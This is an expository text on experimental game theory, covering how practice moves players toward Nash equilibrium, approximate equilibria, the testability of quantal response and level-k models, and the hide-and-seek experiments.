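The lopsided matching pennies game shows how this could work. Goeree and Holt's subjects played Top 96% of the time and Left 16% of the time. Suppose the same people kept playing with changing partners. At these frequencies Right pays Column almost twice as much as Left, so more Column players would switch to it. Once fewer than 12.5% chose Left, Bottom would pay Row more than Top, and Row players would start to leave Top. Once fewer than half chose Top, Left would pay Column more than Right. Play would circle around 50% Top and 12.5% Left, the only point where neither side can gain by changing. Each player only has to notice which action has been paying better, without working out what the other side expects.

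The incentive to change weakens as play gets closer to equilibrium. When Column chooses Left 20% of the time, Top pays Row 24 cents more than Bottom. At 14% the difference is about 5 cents, and at 13% it is less than 2 cents. A Row player could need hundreds of rounds to notice a 2-cent difference when individual payoffs range from 40 to 320 cents.

Crawford and colleagues, who favour level-k models for initial play, accept the learning argument for familiar games and note that some kinds of learning do not require players to know that they are in a game. The theory is less informative about how long learning takes. Fudenberg and Levine (2016), in *Whither Game Theory?*, argue for using models of learning to improve game theory's predictions, and single out the speed of learning as something economists need to understand better.

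### Games in which practice works

In the guessing game, players who never reason more than one or two steps can still come close to the equilibrium of 0 through practice. Nagel's first-round average was 37.2 when the target was two-thirds of the average. If everyone in each later round guessed two-thirds of the previous average, the average would fall to 24.8, then 16.5, then 11.0, and would be below 1 after nine rounds. If everyone thought one step further and guessed four-ninths of the previous average, it would take five rounds. Guesses did fall over the rounds in Nagel's experiment and in a 1998 study by Teck-Hua Ho, Colin Camerer and Keith Weigelt.

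Bidding in an auction experiment that Alvin Roth and colleagues ran in 1991 converged completely to equilibrium. Nine buyers bid in steps of five cents for an object worth $10 to each of them. The highest bidder won, and a lottery settled ties. If the highest bid so far is x, matching it gives at best an even chance of earning 10 − x, while raising it by five cents earns 9.95 − x for certain, which is better whenever x is below $9.90. If everyone bids $9.90, raising is still better, because a certain five cents is worth more than a one-in-nine chance of ten cents. The equilibrium price is therefore $9.95 or $10. According to Levine, every auction had reached one of those prices by the seventh round, and most had done so much earlier.

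Levine and Thomas Palfrey tried a harder game in 2007, an election in which voting was costly. They divided students at the University of California, Los Angeles into two parties of unequal size, with between 3 and 51 voters in total. Each member of the winning party received 37 cents, and a tie split the prize. Each voter also drew a private cost of voting between 0 and 18.5 cents. A single vote can turn a defeat into a tie or a tie into a win, and either change is worth 18.5 cents to the voter. It therefore makes sense to vote only if

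$$\text{cost} < 18.5 \times \Pr(\text{the vote changes the result})$$

That probability depends on how many others vote, which depends on their own calculations, so Levine and Palfrey needed a computer to find the equilibrium. They let each student take part in fifty elections rather than expecting the students to work it out. The frequencies of close results and of wins by the smaller party almost exactly matched the equilibrium predictions, which had no parameters fitted to the data.

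Many individual voters, however, voted when it cost them more than it was worth or stayed home when they should have voted. They did so less often when the errors were expensive. A QRE with one fitted λ describes these individual choices very well and makes roughly the same predictions as Nash equilibrium for the elections as a whole. Levine explains that the errors offset each other, because when some people vote too often, others have less reason to vote.

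In the traveller's dilemma, by contrast, one player's high claim makes a high claim more attractive to the other. In the repeated version that Capra and colleagues ran, claims stayed far from the Nash equilibrium when the penalty was small. Whether experienced players end up near Nash equilibrium therefore depends partly on whether the game dampens or amplifies errors.

### The small-losses argument

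In his second defence, Levine measures failure by how much more money each player could have made, given what the others did, rather than by how far people's choices are from the predicted ones. This amount is zero for every player in a Nash equilibrium and at most some small amount ε in an approximate equilibrium, a concept that Roy Radner introduced in 1980.

In the lopsided matching pennies game, Row players chose Top 96% of the time, far from the 50% that Nash equilibrium predicts, but their choices lost them little money. The one Row player in 25 who chose Bottom could expect to earn about 11 cents less than by choosing Top, an average loss of less than half a cent across all 25. The four Column players who chose Left could expect to earn about 37 cents less each than by choosing Right, an average loss of 6 cents across all 25. The most a player could have expected to earn was about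 80 cents in either role.

Levine and Zheng (2010), in *The Relationship of Economic Theory to Experiments*, mapped every combination of choice frequencies in which players lose no more than these subjects did. Column's frequency of Left must lie between about 10% and 20%, because each additional percentage point of Left raises the value of Top relative to Bottom by 3.2 cents, and Row's losses grow quickly if Column moves far from 12.5%. Row's frequency of Top can vary widely, because Column has only 40 cents at stake in either choice. On this view, the 16% Left that Goeree and Holt observed supports the theory, and the 96% Top does not contradict it.

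The students played the game once and had no chance to learn, so Levine does not claim they were in equilibrium. He suggests altruism may also have played a part, because a Column player who picks Left when Row picks Top gives up 40 cents to hand Row an additional 280. QRE with some altruistic players fits the 320-cent version well but explains only about half the departure from Nash in the 44-cent version.

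Losses were small in other experiments too. In *Measuring Players' Losses in Experimental Games*, Fudenberg and Levine (1997) estimated average losses of 3 to 64 cents per player in games with stakes of $2 to $30. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. If people care only about money, the proposer should offer a nickel, but real proposers often offer half. Levine, in his book, puts the average loss in this game at 99 cents per player, above the range in the 1997 paper. The two figures may count losses differently, since the paper allows for choices that looked best given what a player had been able to observe. Most of the loss came from proposers who misjudged which offers others would reject. Someone who always offers half never finds out that a slightly lower offer would have been accepted, so practice does not correct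 the mistake.

Levine acknowledges that the argument permits too many outcomes. If players may earn up to 99 cents less than their best response would give them, an offer of $5 and an offer of 5 cents are both approximate equilibria of the ultimatum game. In the traveller's dilemma with the 5-cent penalty, claims of 300 are also an approximate equilibrium, because undercutting gains only 4 cents. Each traveller then earns 300 cents instead of the 180 they would earn in the exact equilibrium. A theory that allows both outcomes gives little help to a seller or regulator trying to predict a price.

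Small losses help explain why practice sometimes doesn't bring people all the way to Nash equilibrium. If a mistake costs a cent or two a round, people have little reason to correct it and may not even be able to see it. QRE starts from the same observation and also predicts how often people will make each mistake.

### Twelve games played 200 times

Games with a mixed equilibrium are a hard test of the argument that players learn to play equilibrium, because the incentive to adjust disappears as they approach it. Selten and Chmura (2008) ran the largest such test in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games*. They used 12 games with two actions per player and a single equilibrium, in which both players mix. Each of the 108 groups had four people in each role, for a total of 864 participants, and played one game for 200 rounds with random matching.

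In six of the games, the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total, so they cannot both gain by cooperating. Each of these constant-sum games is paired with a game that has different payoffs but the same Nash equilibrium. Twelve groups played each constant-sum game, and six played its counterpart. Row chooses Up or Down, and Column chooses Left or Right.

| Games | Up, Nash | Up, constant-sum | Up, partner | Left, Nash | Left, constant-sum | Left, partner |
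|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7 | 9% | 8% | 14% | 91% | 69% | 56% |
| 2 and 8 | 18% | 22% | 25% | 73% | 53% | 59% |
| 3 and 9 | 27% | 20% | 25% | 91% | 79% | 83% |
| 4 and 10 | 36% | 29% | 37% | 82% | 74% | 70% |
| 5 and 11 | 36% | 33% | 33% | 73% | 66% | 65% |

In games 6 and 12, where the equilibrium is closest to an even split, play was within about four percentage points of the equilibrium. In all 12 games, though, Column players chose Left less often than the equilibrium requires, by as much as 35 points, and chance would not produce errors in the same direction every time. Play got closer to Nash equilibrium in the second hundred rounds, but the ranking of the theories stayed almost the same.

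Selten and Chmura compared Nash equilibrium and QRE with three other theories of where play settles after practice. All three give definite predictions for the lopsided matching pennies game.

- In action-sampling equilibrium, players remember seven of the other side's past choices and best respond to that sample. One Left among seven is 14%, which is above 12.5%, so Row picks Bottom only if all seven were Right. Column picks Left only if at most three of seven were Top. These rules are consistent with each other when Row plays Top 68% of the time and Column plays Left 15%.
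- In payoff-sampling equilibrium, players remember six of their own payoffs from each action and pick the action with the higher total. A single 320 among six Tops gives Row at least 520 cents, while six Bottoms give at most 480. The result is 64% Top and 16% Left.
- In impulse balance equilibrium, players look back after each round at what the other action would have paid. If it would have paid more, they feel an impulse towards it, in proportion to the difference. Play settles when the impulses in the two directions balance.

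The last of these can be solved by hand. Let Row play Top with probability p and Column play Left with probability q. Row feels an impulse of 40 cents towards Bottom after Top-Right, and of 280 cents towards Top after Bottom-Left. Column feels an impulse of 40 cents towards Right after Top-Left, and of 40 cents towards Left after Bottom-Right. The impulses balance when

$$40\,p(1-q) = 280\,(1-p)q \qquad \text{and} \qquad 40\,pq = 40\,(1-p)(1-q)$$

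The solution is 73% Top (odds of √7 to 1) and 27% Left. The theory also counts losses double, where a loss is any payoff below the amount a player can guarantee, but this has no effect here because neither player can get less than 40 cents. In Ochs's similar game, impulse balance predicts 67% Top and 33% Left, and people played 61% Top and 30% Left in rounds 33 to 48.

All three theories predict that Row will favour Top, so they allow for an own-payoff effect even among experienced players. Selten and Chmura scored each theory by the squared distance between its prediction and what each group did, averaged over the 12 games. The table shows their original scores, where lower is better. No theory could score below 0.006, because groups playing the same game differed by that much.

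| Theory | Original score | Top in the lopsided game | Left in the lopsided game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse balance | 0.010 | 73% | 27% |
| Payoff-sampling | 0.010 | 64% | 16% |
| Action-sampling | 0.012 | 68% | 15% |
| QRE | 0.028 | 50–85%, depending on λ | 12.5–50%, depending on λ |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.032 | 50% | 12.5% |

On these figures, QRE fitted hardly better than Nash equilibrium. Selten and Chmura had fitted a single λ to all 12 games, and their estimate was so high that the QRE nearly coincided with the Nash equilibrium. This was due to computational errors in the paper, though they had suspected that one value could not suit games with such different structures. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011) reanalysed the data and corrected the errors in a comment with the same title. Nash equilibrium still fitted worst, but the other four theories now fitted about equally well.

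They also asked whether impulse balance did well because it counts losses double, which the other theories do not. When they added the same loss aversion to the other theories, those theories fit data from earlier experiments better than impulse balance did.

Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011) accepted the corrections in a reply but thought that calling the four theories equal went too far. Over all 108 groups, payoff-sampling beat QRE at the 5% significance level and action-sampling did so at the 10% level, which is weak evidence. Impulse balance beat QRE only in the six non-constant-sum games, and QRE did not significantly beat any of the three. They also pointed out that the loss aversion result came from one game in an earlier experiment. In their own 12 games, adding loss aversion made Nash equilibrium and the two sampling theories worse and made no significant overall difference to QRE.

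The two sides agree that Nash equilibrium comes last. After the corrections, impulse balance and the two sampling theories are statistically tied, and QRE is either level with them or slightly behind. The remaining dispute is partly about whether a theory should have a parameter to fit. Impulse balance has none, so it makes a prediction before anyone has seen the data. Selten and colleagues regard this as a clear advantage, while Brunner and colleagues think it makes the theory less suitable for empirical work. The corrected results remove the original evidence against QRE, but they don't show that it is better than simple rules based on memory or regret.

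The shortfall also appears beyond these small games. Mookherjee and Sopher (1997) had people repeatedly play constant-sum games with four or six actions each and found substantial departures from equilibrium. A model in which people favour actions that have paid well on average best explained how play changed over time. They found little support for the idea that people best respond, with some noise, to how often opponents have chosen each action. Chmura, Goerg and Selten (2012) report that impulse balance also has an advantage over Nash equilibrium in games between two competing firms.

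Levine accepts much of the learning argument in *Theory and Long Term Play in Experimental Economics*, a set of lecture slides. He writes that play stabilises when people repeat a game many times, but that Nash equilibrium does poorly in a wide variety of experiments. People do settle down with practice, then, but often not at a Nash equilibrium.

### Professionals, lotteries and electricity firms

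Professionals have years of practice, compared with an hour or two for laboratory subjects. In 2003, Ignacio Palacios-Huerta examined penalty kicks in professional football. The kicker and the goalkeeper choose a side at practically the same moment, so a penalty resembles matching pennies. If both play the mixed equilibrium, a kicker should score equally often on either side, because otherwise he would do better to favour one. Kickers should also be unpredictable from one kick to the next. The players in the study came close to both predictions.

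Footballers have more at stake than students and may face opponents who have studied their past kicks. Selten and Chmura make a similar point about laboratory games in which the same two people play each other repeatedly. A player who worries about being predictable to one opponent may play closer to equilibrium than one who meets a different stranger each round. Their own results come from random matching and therefore may not carry over to sport.

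A Swedish lottery tested equilibrium predictions with a large number of players. Each person picked a whole number, and the lowest number picked by only one person won. This rule makes low numbers attractive, but others are also likely to pick them, so in equilibrium players randomize, choosing lower numbers with higher probability. Robert Östling, Joseph Wang, Eileen Chou and Colin Camerer found in 2011 that early play departed systematically from equilibrium and moved closer to it over the following weeks. They used a cognitive hierarchy model to explain the early departures. The results are much what defenders of the learning argument would expect, with limited reasoning at the start and movement toward equilibrium over time.

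Experience did not have the same effect on every firm in the Texas electricity market, which Ali Hortaçsu, Fernando Luco, Steven Puller and Dongni Zhu studied in 2019. Generating firms there bid repeatedly to supply power, and the researchers estimated each firm's costs to work out its most profitable bid. Large firms bid close to this benchmark, while small firms were much further from it. The researchers described the differences with a cognitive hierarchy in which larger firms reason at higher levels. A large firm has more to gain from a better bid and can spread the expense of a skilled trading desk over more sales. This fits the small-losses argument, but small firms still gave up profits, so years in the same market do not guarantee equilibrium play.

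### What practice leaves undecided

Practice reliably corrects mistakes that are expensive and easy to notice, as in the auction. It is much less effective at correcting small mistakes, or mistakes that keep players from seeing the evidence that would correct them. For example, a player who always offers half in the ultimatum game never learns whether a lower offer would be accepted. Practice may also change how people reason without taking them all the way to equilibrium.

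Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, tested this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player earns 25 points if both defect and R points if both cooperate. If only one defects, the defector earns 50 and the cooperator 12. After every round there is a 75% chance of another, so a game lasts four rounds on average. Each of the 394 participants, all students at Purdue University, played 25 such games with changing partners, and R was 32, 40 or 48 depending on the group.

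The level-k model is uninformative for a single round of this game, because defecting is always best and every level above 0 defects. Gill and Rosokha therefore applied it to plans for a whole game. At the start of each game, students chose one of ten plans, such as "always defect" or "Grim", which means cooperating until the partner defects and then defecting for good. In the first and last games, they also reported how likely they thought others were to choose each plan.

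These beliefs matter because students at different levels can choose the same plan. One student may always defect because she expects others to choose plans at random, which is level-1 reasoning. Another may always defect because she expects others to be at level 1 and so to always defect, which is level-2 reasoning. Gill and Rosokha classified students by plans and beliefs together, allowing for small errors in both, and a substantial fraction fitted level 1 or level 2. Students were more likely to be at level 2, and less likely to be at level 1, in the last game than in the first. Those who scored higher on a test of abstract reasoning were also more likely to be at level 2. The main classification stops at level 2, so it can't show whether more practice would move people to higher levels.

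The game also has more than one Nash equilibrium, and learning alone cannot settle which one players will reach. Two Grim players cooperate and earn 4R on average, which is 128, 160 or 192 points. A player who always defects against Grim earns 50 in the first round and then 25 per round for three more rounds on average, a total of 125. Both players using Grim is therefore an equilibrium at all three values of R. Both players always defecting is also an equilibrium, since always defecting earns 100 against a partner who does the same, while Grim earns 87.

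Which of the two plans pays better depends on how many other people start out with each. Suppose these are the only plans in use. Grim does better if the share of Grim players is above

$$\frac{13}{4R - 112}$$

This threshold is 81% when R is 32, 27% when R is 40, and 16% when R is 48. With R at 40, a group in which 35% start with Grim will find that cooperation earns more and move towards it, while a group in which only 20% do will find that defection earns more and move towards that. Both groups learn in the same sensible way, and both can end up in a Nash equilibrium.

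Crawford and colleagues therefore argue that models of initial play are useful even when people have finished learning. When a game has several equilibria, people's first choices help determine which one they reach, and Nash equilibrium does not predict those choices. The students' later behaviour depended on their early experience, as this argument requires. In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, Gill and Rosokha found that students who happened to meet a cooperative partner cooperated more afterwards and became more optimistic about what others would do.

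## Can the models be proved wrong?

Nash equilibrium has no parameters to adjust, so a single experiment can contradict it. To use a quantal response or level-k model, the researcher must first choose a distribution for players' errors or decide how a level-0 player behaves. With enough freedom in those choices, a model could fit any data, so a good fit would not be evidence for it.

### Errors that fit any behaviour

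Applications of QRE almost always assume that the random disturbances to a player's payoffs are independent and come from the same distribution. Haile and colleagues proved that if a researcher drops either half of that assumption while keeping the other, QRE can fit any pattern of play in a single game, provided each action has a positive probability. The result holds for every game with simultaneous choices and finitely many players and actions, even if each disturbance must average zero.

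Goeree and colleagues illustrate this with one person choosing between an option worth 1 and an option worth 2. Suppose we want the person to pick the worse option 90% of the time.

- With independent disturbances, leave the better option undisturbed. Let the worse option's disturbance be +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, which averages zero. Nine times out of ten, the worse option then appears to be worth 3.
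- With identical distributions, let the better option's disturbance be any number from −10 to 10, all equally likely. The worse option's disturbance is that number plus 2, or minus 18 if adding 2 would take it above 10. Both disturbances are now uniform between −10 and 10, but the worse option looks better whenever the first number is below 8, which happens 90% of the time.

The same method works for any probability p. In the independent case, the disturbance is +2 with probability p and −2p/(1 − p) otherwise.

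Players in a QRE correctly anticipate what others do, so the pattern of play to be explained determines every action's expected payoff. The researcher can then choose each player's disturbances separately to fit that pattern. Suppose that in the lopsided matching pennies game only 10% of Row players chose Top while 90% of Column players chose Left. Top would be worth 292 cents and Bottom 44, so 90% of Row players would be giving up 248 cents. This is still a quantal response if the disturbance to Bottom is +300 with probability 0.9 and −2,700 with probability 0.1. For Column, Left is worth 76 cents and Right 44, and a disturbance to Right of +40 with probability 0.1 and about −4.4 otherwise leads 90% of players to choose Left.

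Haile and colleagues do not think this discredits QRE. They conclude that a good fit in one game, however many times people play it, is uninformative unless the researcher has restricted the errors in advance. The theorem also matters outside the laboratory, where researchers often use behaviour to infer payoffs they can't observe, such as firms' costs. If any payoffs are compatible with any behaviour, researchers can't learn anything about payoffs from behaviour in a single game.

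### What the logit model rules out

Logit QRE with one λ is far more restrictive because it has only one number to adjust. In the lopsided game, its predictions form a curve that runs from an even split at λ = 0 to the Nash equilibrium. It predicts that Row never plays Top more than 85% of the time, and that if Row plays Top 80% of the time, Column plays Left either 20% or 41% of the time. With three actions per player, it takes four independent probabilities to describe how both players play, and logit QRE still allows only combinations that lie on a set of curves.

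A curve can still pass close to most of the plausible results. Haile and colleagues give an example from a game McKelvey and Palfrey studied, in which each player has three actions and one becomes unattractive as soon as there is any noise. Above some value of λ, almost nobody takes that action, and as λ varies, the predictions cover nearly every split between the other two in which the better action is at least as common, a restriction almost any sensible theory would imply. Haile and colleagues recommend working out all the outcomes a model can produce in a game before drawing conclusions from how well it fits.

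Letting λ differ between players also loosens the restriction. Goeree and colleagues show that in asymmetric matching pennies, giving each player a separate λ expands the set of possible outcomes from a curve to a region.

### Regular quantal response equilibrium

Goeree and colleagues discuss that region in their reply to an earlier draft of the theorem. They agree that errors need restrictions, but propose to restrict choices directly. Let π_ij be player i's expected payoff from action j, and P_ij the probability that player i chooses it. In a regular QRE, beliefs are correct and the choice probabilities satisfy four axioms.

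- Interiority: every action has a positive probability, so P_ij > 0.
- Continuity: P_ij is a continuous and differentiable function of the player's expected payoffs, so a tiny change in payoffs never makes choices jump.
- Responsiveness: if an action's expected payoff rises and the others stay the same, the player chooses it more often, so ∂P_ij/∂π_ij > 0.
- Monotonicity: a player chooses better actions more often than worse ones, so P_ij > P_ik whenever π_ij > π_ik.

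Monotonicity rules out the person who picks the worse option 90% of the time. It holds whenever the disturbances are interchangeable, meaning that swapping the action labels doesn't change the disturbances' joint distribution. This condition is weaker than requiring them to be independent and identically distributed. Less contrived errors can break monotonicity too. Suppose three options are worth 1, 2 and 3, and the disturbances are normal with a variance of 10 for the first and 0.01 for the others. A player then picks the worst option about 26% of the time and the middle one almost never.

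The axioms also allow some choice rules that adding random errors to payoffs cannot produce. In one such rule, the odds of choosing one action over another depend on the ratio of their payoffs instead of the difference. This fits the observation that people rarely make a 25-cent error when pennies are at stake but often do when hundreds of dollars are.

In the lopsided game, monotonicity alone excludes most outcomes. Top is better for Row if Column plays Left more than 12.5% of the time, and Right is better for Column if Row plays Top more than half the time. If Row mostly played Bottom, Column would mostly play Left, but then Top would be better for Row, and Row would mostly play Top. Row must therefore play Top more than half the time, and Column must play Left between 12.5% and 50% of the time. The same reasoning gives the ranges for the other two versions.

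| Row's payoff in Top-Left | Top, regular QRE | Left, regular QRE | Share of all outcomes allowed | Top and Left, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 50% | a single point | 48%, 48% |
| 320 | above 50% | 12.5–50% | 18.75% | 96%, 16% |
| 44 | below 50% | 50–91% | 20.5% | 8%, 80% |

Regular QRE never allows more than 25% of the possible combinations of choice frequencies, however large Row's payoff. The allowed regions for 320 and 44 cents touch only at the even split, so the prediction that Row's majority switches sides does not depend on errors being the same in both versions. The choice frequencies in Goeree and Holt's experiment fell inside both regions, including at 96% Top and 8% Top, which logit QRE with one λ cannot produce. Regular QRE can accommodate these results because it predicts much less precisely. Responsiveness also requires Top to become more common and Left less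 common as Row's payoff rises, and both did.

Regular QRE can also fail. In Goeree and colleagues' matching pennies game, each player chooses between a safe and a risky option, and the results contradict regular QRE unless the model allows for risk aversion.

### Tests across related games

The theorem lets a researcher choose new errors for every game, so Haile and colleagues propose two tests, in addition to regular QRE, that require the errors to stay the same when the game changes.

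One test of quantal response equilibrium compares games that differ only in payoffs. The researcher uses the observed frequencies of play to compute each action's average payoff in each game, then ranks the actions by how much that payoff rose between the games. If the error distribution did not change, the model predicts that the share of choices going to the top-ranked action will not fall, and neither will the combined share of the top two, the top three and so on. For example, if the average payoffs of A, B and C go from 50 each to 80, 60 and 40, neither the share of A nor the combined share of A and B should fall. The researcher doesn't need to predict how opponents will react to the new payoffs, because the observed frequencies already include their reaction.

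With two actions, the test is whether a player chooses an action more often when its advantage over the other is larger. Goeree and Holt's subjects do so in both roles.

| Row's payoff in Top-Left | Gain from Top over Bottom, cents | Top | Gain from Left over Right, cents | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | −4.8 | 8% | 33.6 | 80% |
| 80 | −1.6 | 48% | 1.6 | 48% |
| 320 | 11.2 | 96% | −36.8 | 16% |

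Column's payoffs were the same in all three versions, so the test for Column requires only the weaker assumption that a player's errors do not depend on the opponent's payoffs.

Haile and colleagues' other test removes actions instead of changing payoffs, using conditions that H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak worked out for individual choice in 1960. If the errors attached to the remaining options stay the same, removing an option can never make another less popular. A subtler condition is that if people choose A over B 90% of the time and A over C 90% of the time, they must choose A at least 80% of the time when all three are available, because B and C can each beat A in at most 10% of cases. Three options and their three pairs give nine such conditions.

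In most games, removing one of a player's actions changes how opponents behave, and so changes what the player's remaining actions are worth. Haile and colleagues avoid this problem by using games in which one player moves first and the other sees the move, because the second player's reply to a given move does not depend on which other moves the first player could have made. They consider this approach particularly promising because it lets errors differ between actions and depend on each other. When they wrote, there was little evidence from tests of this kind.

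### The same weakness in level-k models

Level-k models have no theorem like this one, but they have a similar problem in the lopsided matching pennies game. If level 0 plays randomly, levels 2 to 5 together choose all four combinations of actions, so a researcher who can freely choose the share of each level can match any frequencies. For example, if 90% of people were at level 4, who play Bottom and Left, and 10% were at level 2, who play Top and Right, the model would predict the absurd pattern of 10% Top and 90% Left. Evidence from other games that most people are at levels 1 to 3 makes the model testable.

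The choice of level 0 is harder to constrain. Random play is a natural assumption for a game shown as a matrix of numbers, but not for one whose actions have names or positions that attract attention. Researchers then have to decide what attracts a person who is not thinking strategically, and the predictions for every higher level depend on their answer.

### Hide and seek

The longest dispute about level 0 concerns an experiment by Ariel Rubinstein, Amos Tversky and Dana Heller in the 1990s. One player hides a prize in one of four boxes in a row, marked A, B, A and A, and the other player opens one box. In the Nash equilibrium, both choose each box 25% of the time. In one version, 40% of hiders and 45% of seekers chose the third box. Seekers could expect to find the prize 32% of the time, though hiders could have held them to 25% by choosing at random.

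In *Fatal Attraction*, Crawford and Iriberri (2007) pooled this version of the hide-and-seek game with five similar ones, with 624 hiders and 560 seekers in total. The third box or its equivalent attracted 37% of hiders and 46% of seekers. Fixed-point models have difficulty explaining this difference between the roles. If payoffs depend only on winning, QRE predicts 25% for every box at any λ. If seekers are also drawn to boxes that stand out and hiders avoid them equally strongly, the Nash equilibrium makes the third box the most popular, but equally so in both roles, and logit QRE makes it more popular with hiders. The models match the data only if the effect is nearly twice as strong for hiders, and there is no apparent reason why it would be.

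Crawford and Iriberri assumed that level-0 players favour boxes that stand out, in the same way for both roles. B stands out because of its label and the end boxes because of their position, so the third box is the least noticeable. The model fitted the data best when it assumed that the end boxes stood out more than B.

| Level | Estimated share | Hiders choose | Seekers choose |
|---|---|---|---|
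| 1 | 19% | third box | an end |
| 2 | 32% | B or third box | third box |
| 3 | 24% | B or an end | B or third box |
| 4 | 25% | an end | B or an end |

Level-1 hiders avoid the boxes where they expect level-0 seekers to look, level-2 seekers follow them to the third box, and so on. The shares of players at each level imply that 35% of hiders and 44% of seekers choose the third box. An equilibrium model with separate attractions for each role fits slightly better, but Crawford and Iriberri's model did better when they fitted each model to one version of the game and used it to predict the other five. Their model also predicted first-time play well in a similar card game that Barry O'Neill studied in 1987.

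### Does level 0 carry over to other games?

Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014), in *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?*, devised a test that requires no assumption about which box stands out. They used the same boxes in three games: hide and seek, a coordination game in which both players win if they choose the same box, and a discoordination game in which both win if they choose different ones. If level-0 players respond only to labels, they should behave the same way in all three.

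In the coordination game, players at level 1 and above choose whatever level-0 players choose most often, so coordinators' choices reveal the level-0 favourite. Each set of boxes had an obvious odd one out, such as "love" among "hate", "detest" and "dislike", and coordinators chose it more than three-quarters of the time. Level-k theory then predicts that, in the other games, only seekers choose the odd box at level 1, only discoordinators at level 2, only hiders at level 3, and all three at level 4. Averaged over the three roles, the odd box should get at least a third of choices, whatever the mix of levels.

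The experiment had 200 people in the hide-and-seek sessions and 80 in the others. The average was 21.8% with four boxes and 16.4% with eight. Allowing for mistakes, as estimated from the coordination game, lowers the required minimum only to 31.0% and 27.6%, still above both averages. The theory also implies that the number of boxes makes no difference, but discoordinators and hiders chose the odd box significantly less often when there were eight.

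Hargreaves Heap and colleagues also questioned how impressive the original fit was. They sorted the possible results into 18 patterns, based on the hiders' favourite box, the seekers' favourite box, and which role favoured its box more strongly. Plausible versions of Crawford and Iriberri's model could produce seven of them.

Crawford (2018), in *“Fatal Attraction” and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames*, replied that even a naive person can tell a coordination game from hide and seek, so level 0 need not be the same in both. He also argued that coordinators often use team reasoning, in which each player asks which rule would work best if everyone followed it. Their choices would then not reveal level 0. He objected that counting seven patterns in 18 treats all patterns as equally likely, whereas models based on fixed points do not produce the seekers' stronger preference for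 the third box. In Hargreaves Heap and colleagues' own four-box games, seekers favoured the corresponding box, but hiders did not.

Crawford's first argument is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute. If level 0 can change with the type of game, researchers need a rule for how it changes. Team reasoning could provide that rule, but Crawford knows of no definition of team reasoning that extends beyond pure coordination games. He accepts that level-k is not a general theory of how labels affect play and hopes it can be combined with team reasoning.

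The coordination game is one of several ways to measure which box stands out. In *On the Salience-Based Level-k Model*, Wolff used six experiments with the boxes A, B, A and A. In one, 405 people just picked a box, and 38% picked B, 21% the first box, 35% the third and 6% the last. In others, people guessed those percentages or rated how conspicuous each box was. B stood out most in all six, and the third box was never the single least noticeable, contrary to Crawford and Iriberri's assumption. With level 0 based on these measurements, Crawford and Iriberri's model fit the original data worse than under their own assumption, with a log likelihood between −1,635 and −1,616 instead of −1,564. Guessing 25% for every box gave −1,641.

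Wolff improved the fit by assuming that players who are indifferent between boxes favor the conspicuous ones, which raised the log likelihood to −1,570. But the revised model failed in a discoordination game with 72 people. It predicted that B would be the most common choice, at 44%, but only 26% chose B, while 40% chose the third box. Letting each person have their own level 0 did not help, because the best fit then put 91% of people at level 0. Crawford's objection about team reasoning does not apply to discoordination games, so this result is more damaging than the one from coordination games. Wolff nonetheless knows of no other model that explains hide and seek, and suggests that perhaps only a minority of people use level-k reasoning.

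### Predicting a set of outcomes

The disputes over errors and over level 0 both arise because researchers have to fill in details that the theory leaves open. They could instead leave those details open and predict a set of outcomes rather than a single one, as regular QRE does.

Jacob Goeree and Philippos Louis took this further in 2021 with M equilibrium, which also drops the assumption that beliefs are correct. It requires only that players choose actions more often the better they believe them to be, and that their beliefs, even if wrong, rank the actions in the same order as correct beliefs would. It has no parameter to estimate. In the lopsided game, M equilibrium allows the same choices as regular QRE, Top above 50% and Left between 12.5% and 50%, and the Nash equilibrium is a corner of that region. But Row may hold any belief that puts Left above 12.5%. Row players who expected Left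 half the time, when Column actually chose it 16% of the time, would still be right that Top was better. Such beliefs would explain why nearly all of them chose Top, without assuming that their choices were unusually precise.

M equilibrium becomes more restrictive in larger games. Each set of predicted choices has a fixed ranking of every player's actions. With two actions per player, one ranking covers half of a player's possible frequencies. With three actions it covers a sixth, so in a two-player game each set covers at most 1/36 of the possible combinations of frequencies. A game can have several such sets even if it has only one Nash equilibrium. Goeree and Louis ran experiments on such games and found that people had trouble coordinating, which other models did not predict.

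*Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* narrows regular QRE by adding axioms that make the choice rule treat players or actions alike. The narrower model still includes logit QRE as a special case. If Row and Column in the lopsided game must follow the same rule, and only the difference between payoffs matters, then whoever has more to gain from the better option must choose it more often. This requirement cuts the allowed outcomes from 18.75% to about 11% of the total and rules out Goeree and Holt's result. In their experiment, Row players had less to gain from the better option than Column players did, but chose it more often. The gap is three people out of 25, which could be chance, but the 44-cent version shows a gap of the same size in the same direction.

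### Measuring how much a model rules out

The share of outcomes a model allows is a poor measure for comparing a model that allows a region with one that allows only a curve, since a curve has no area. Drew Fudenberg, Wayne Gao and Annie Liang proposed a measure of restrictiveness that avoids this problem. They fit the model to randomly generated data sets and divide its average error by that of a simple baseline. A score near 0 means the model can fit almost anything, so its success with real data is weak evidence. A good fit to real data is informative when the score is near 1, because the model then fits arbitrary data hardly better than the baseline does. They found that some economic models with only a few parameters are very flexible, so the number of parameters is not a reliable guide to flexibility.

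In the lopsided game, regular QRE scores about 0.50 and logit QRE with one λ about 0.57 when every combination of frequencies is treated as equally likely, error is squared distance, and the baseline is an even split. The logit model rules out practically every outcome if the match has to be exact, but its curve bends through the middle of the region that regular QRE allows, so few outcomes in that region are far from it.

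## Do people misjudge others or choose noisily?

In the lopsided matching pennies game, QRE and the cognitive hierarchy model both predict that most Row players will choose Top and most Column players will choose Right. In a QRE the errors are in players' choices, while in level-k and cognitive hierarchy models they are in players' beliefs about each other. Researchers have tried to find out which kind of error people make by recording what they look at, what they say they expect and how they explain their choices.

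### Why choices alone rarely settle it

The two models give similar predictions for the lopsided game, but they attribute very different beliefs to the players.

| | QRE, λ = 0.043 | Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Top, Left | 83%, 24% | 89%, 28% |
| Row's belief about Left | 24%, for everyone | 50% at levels 1 and 2, 34% at level 3 |
| Column's belief about Top | 83%, for everyone | 50% at level 1, 80% at level 2, 86% at level 3 |
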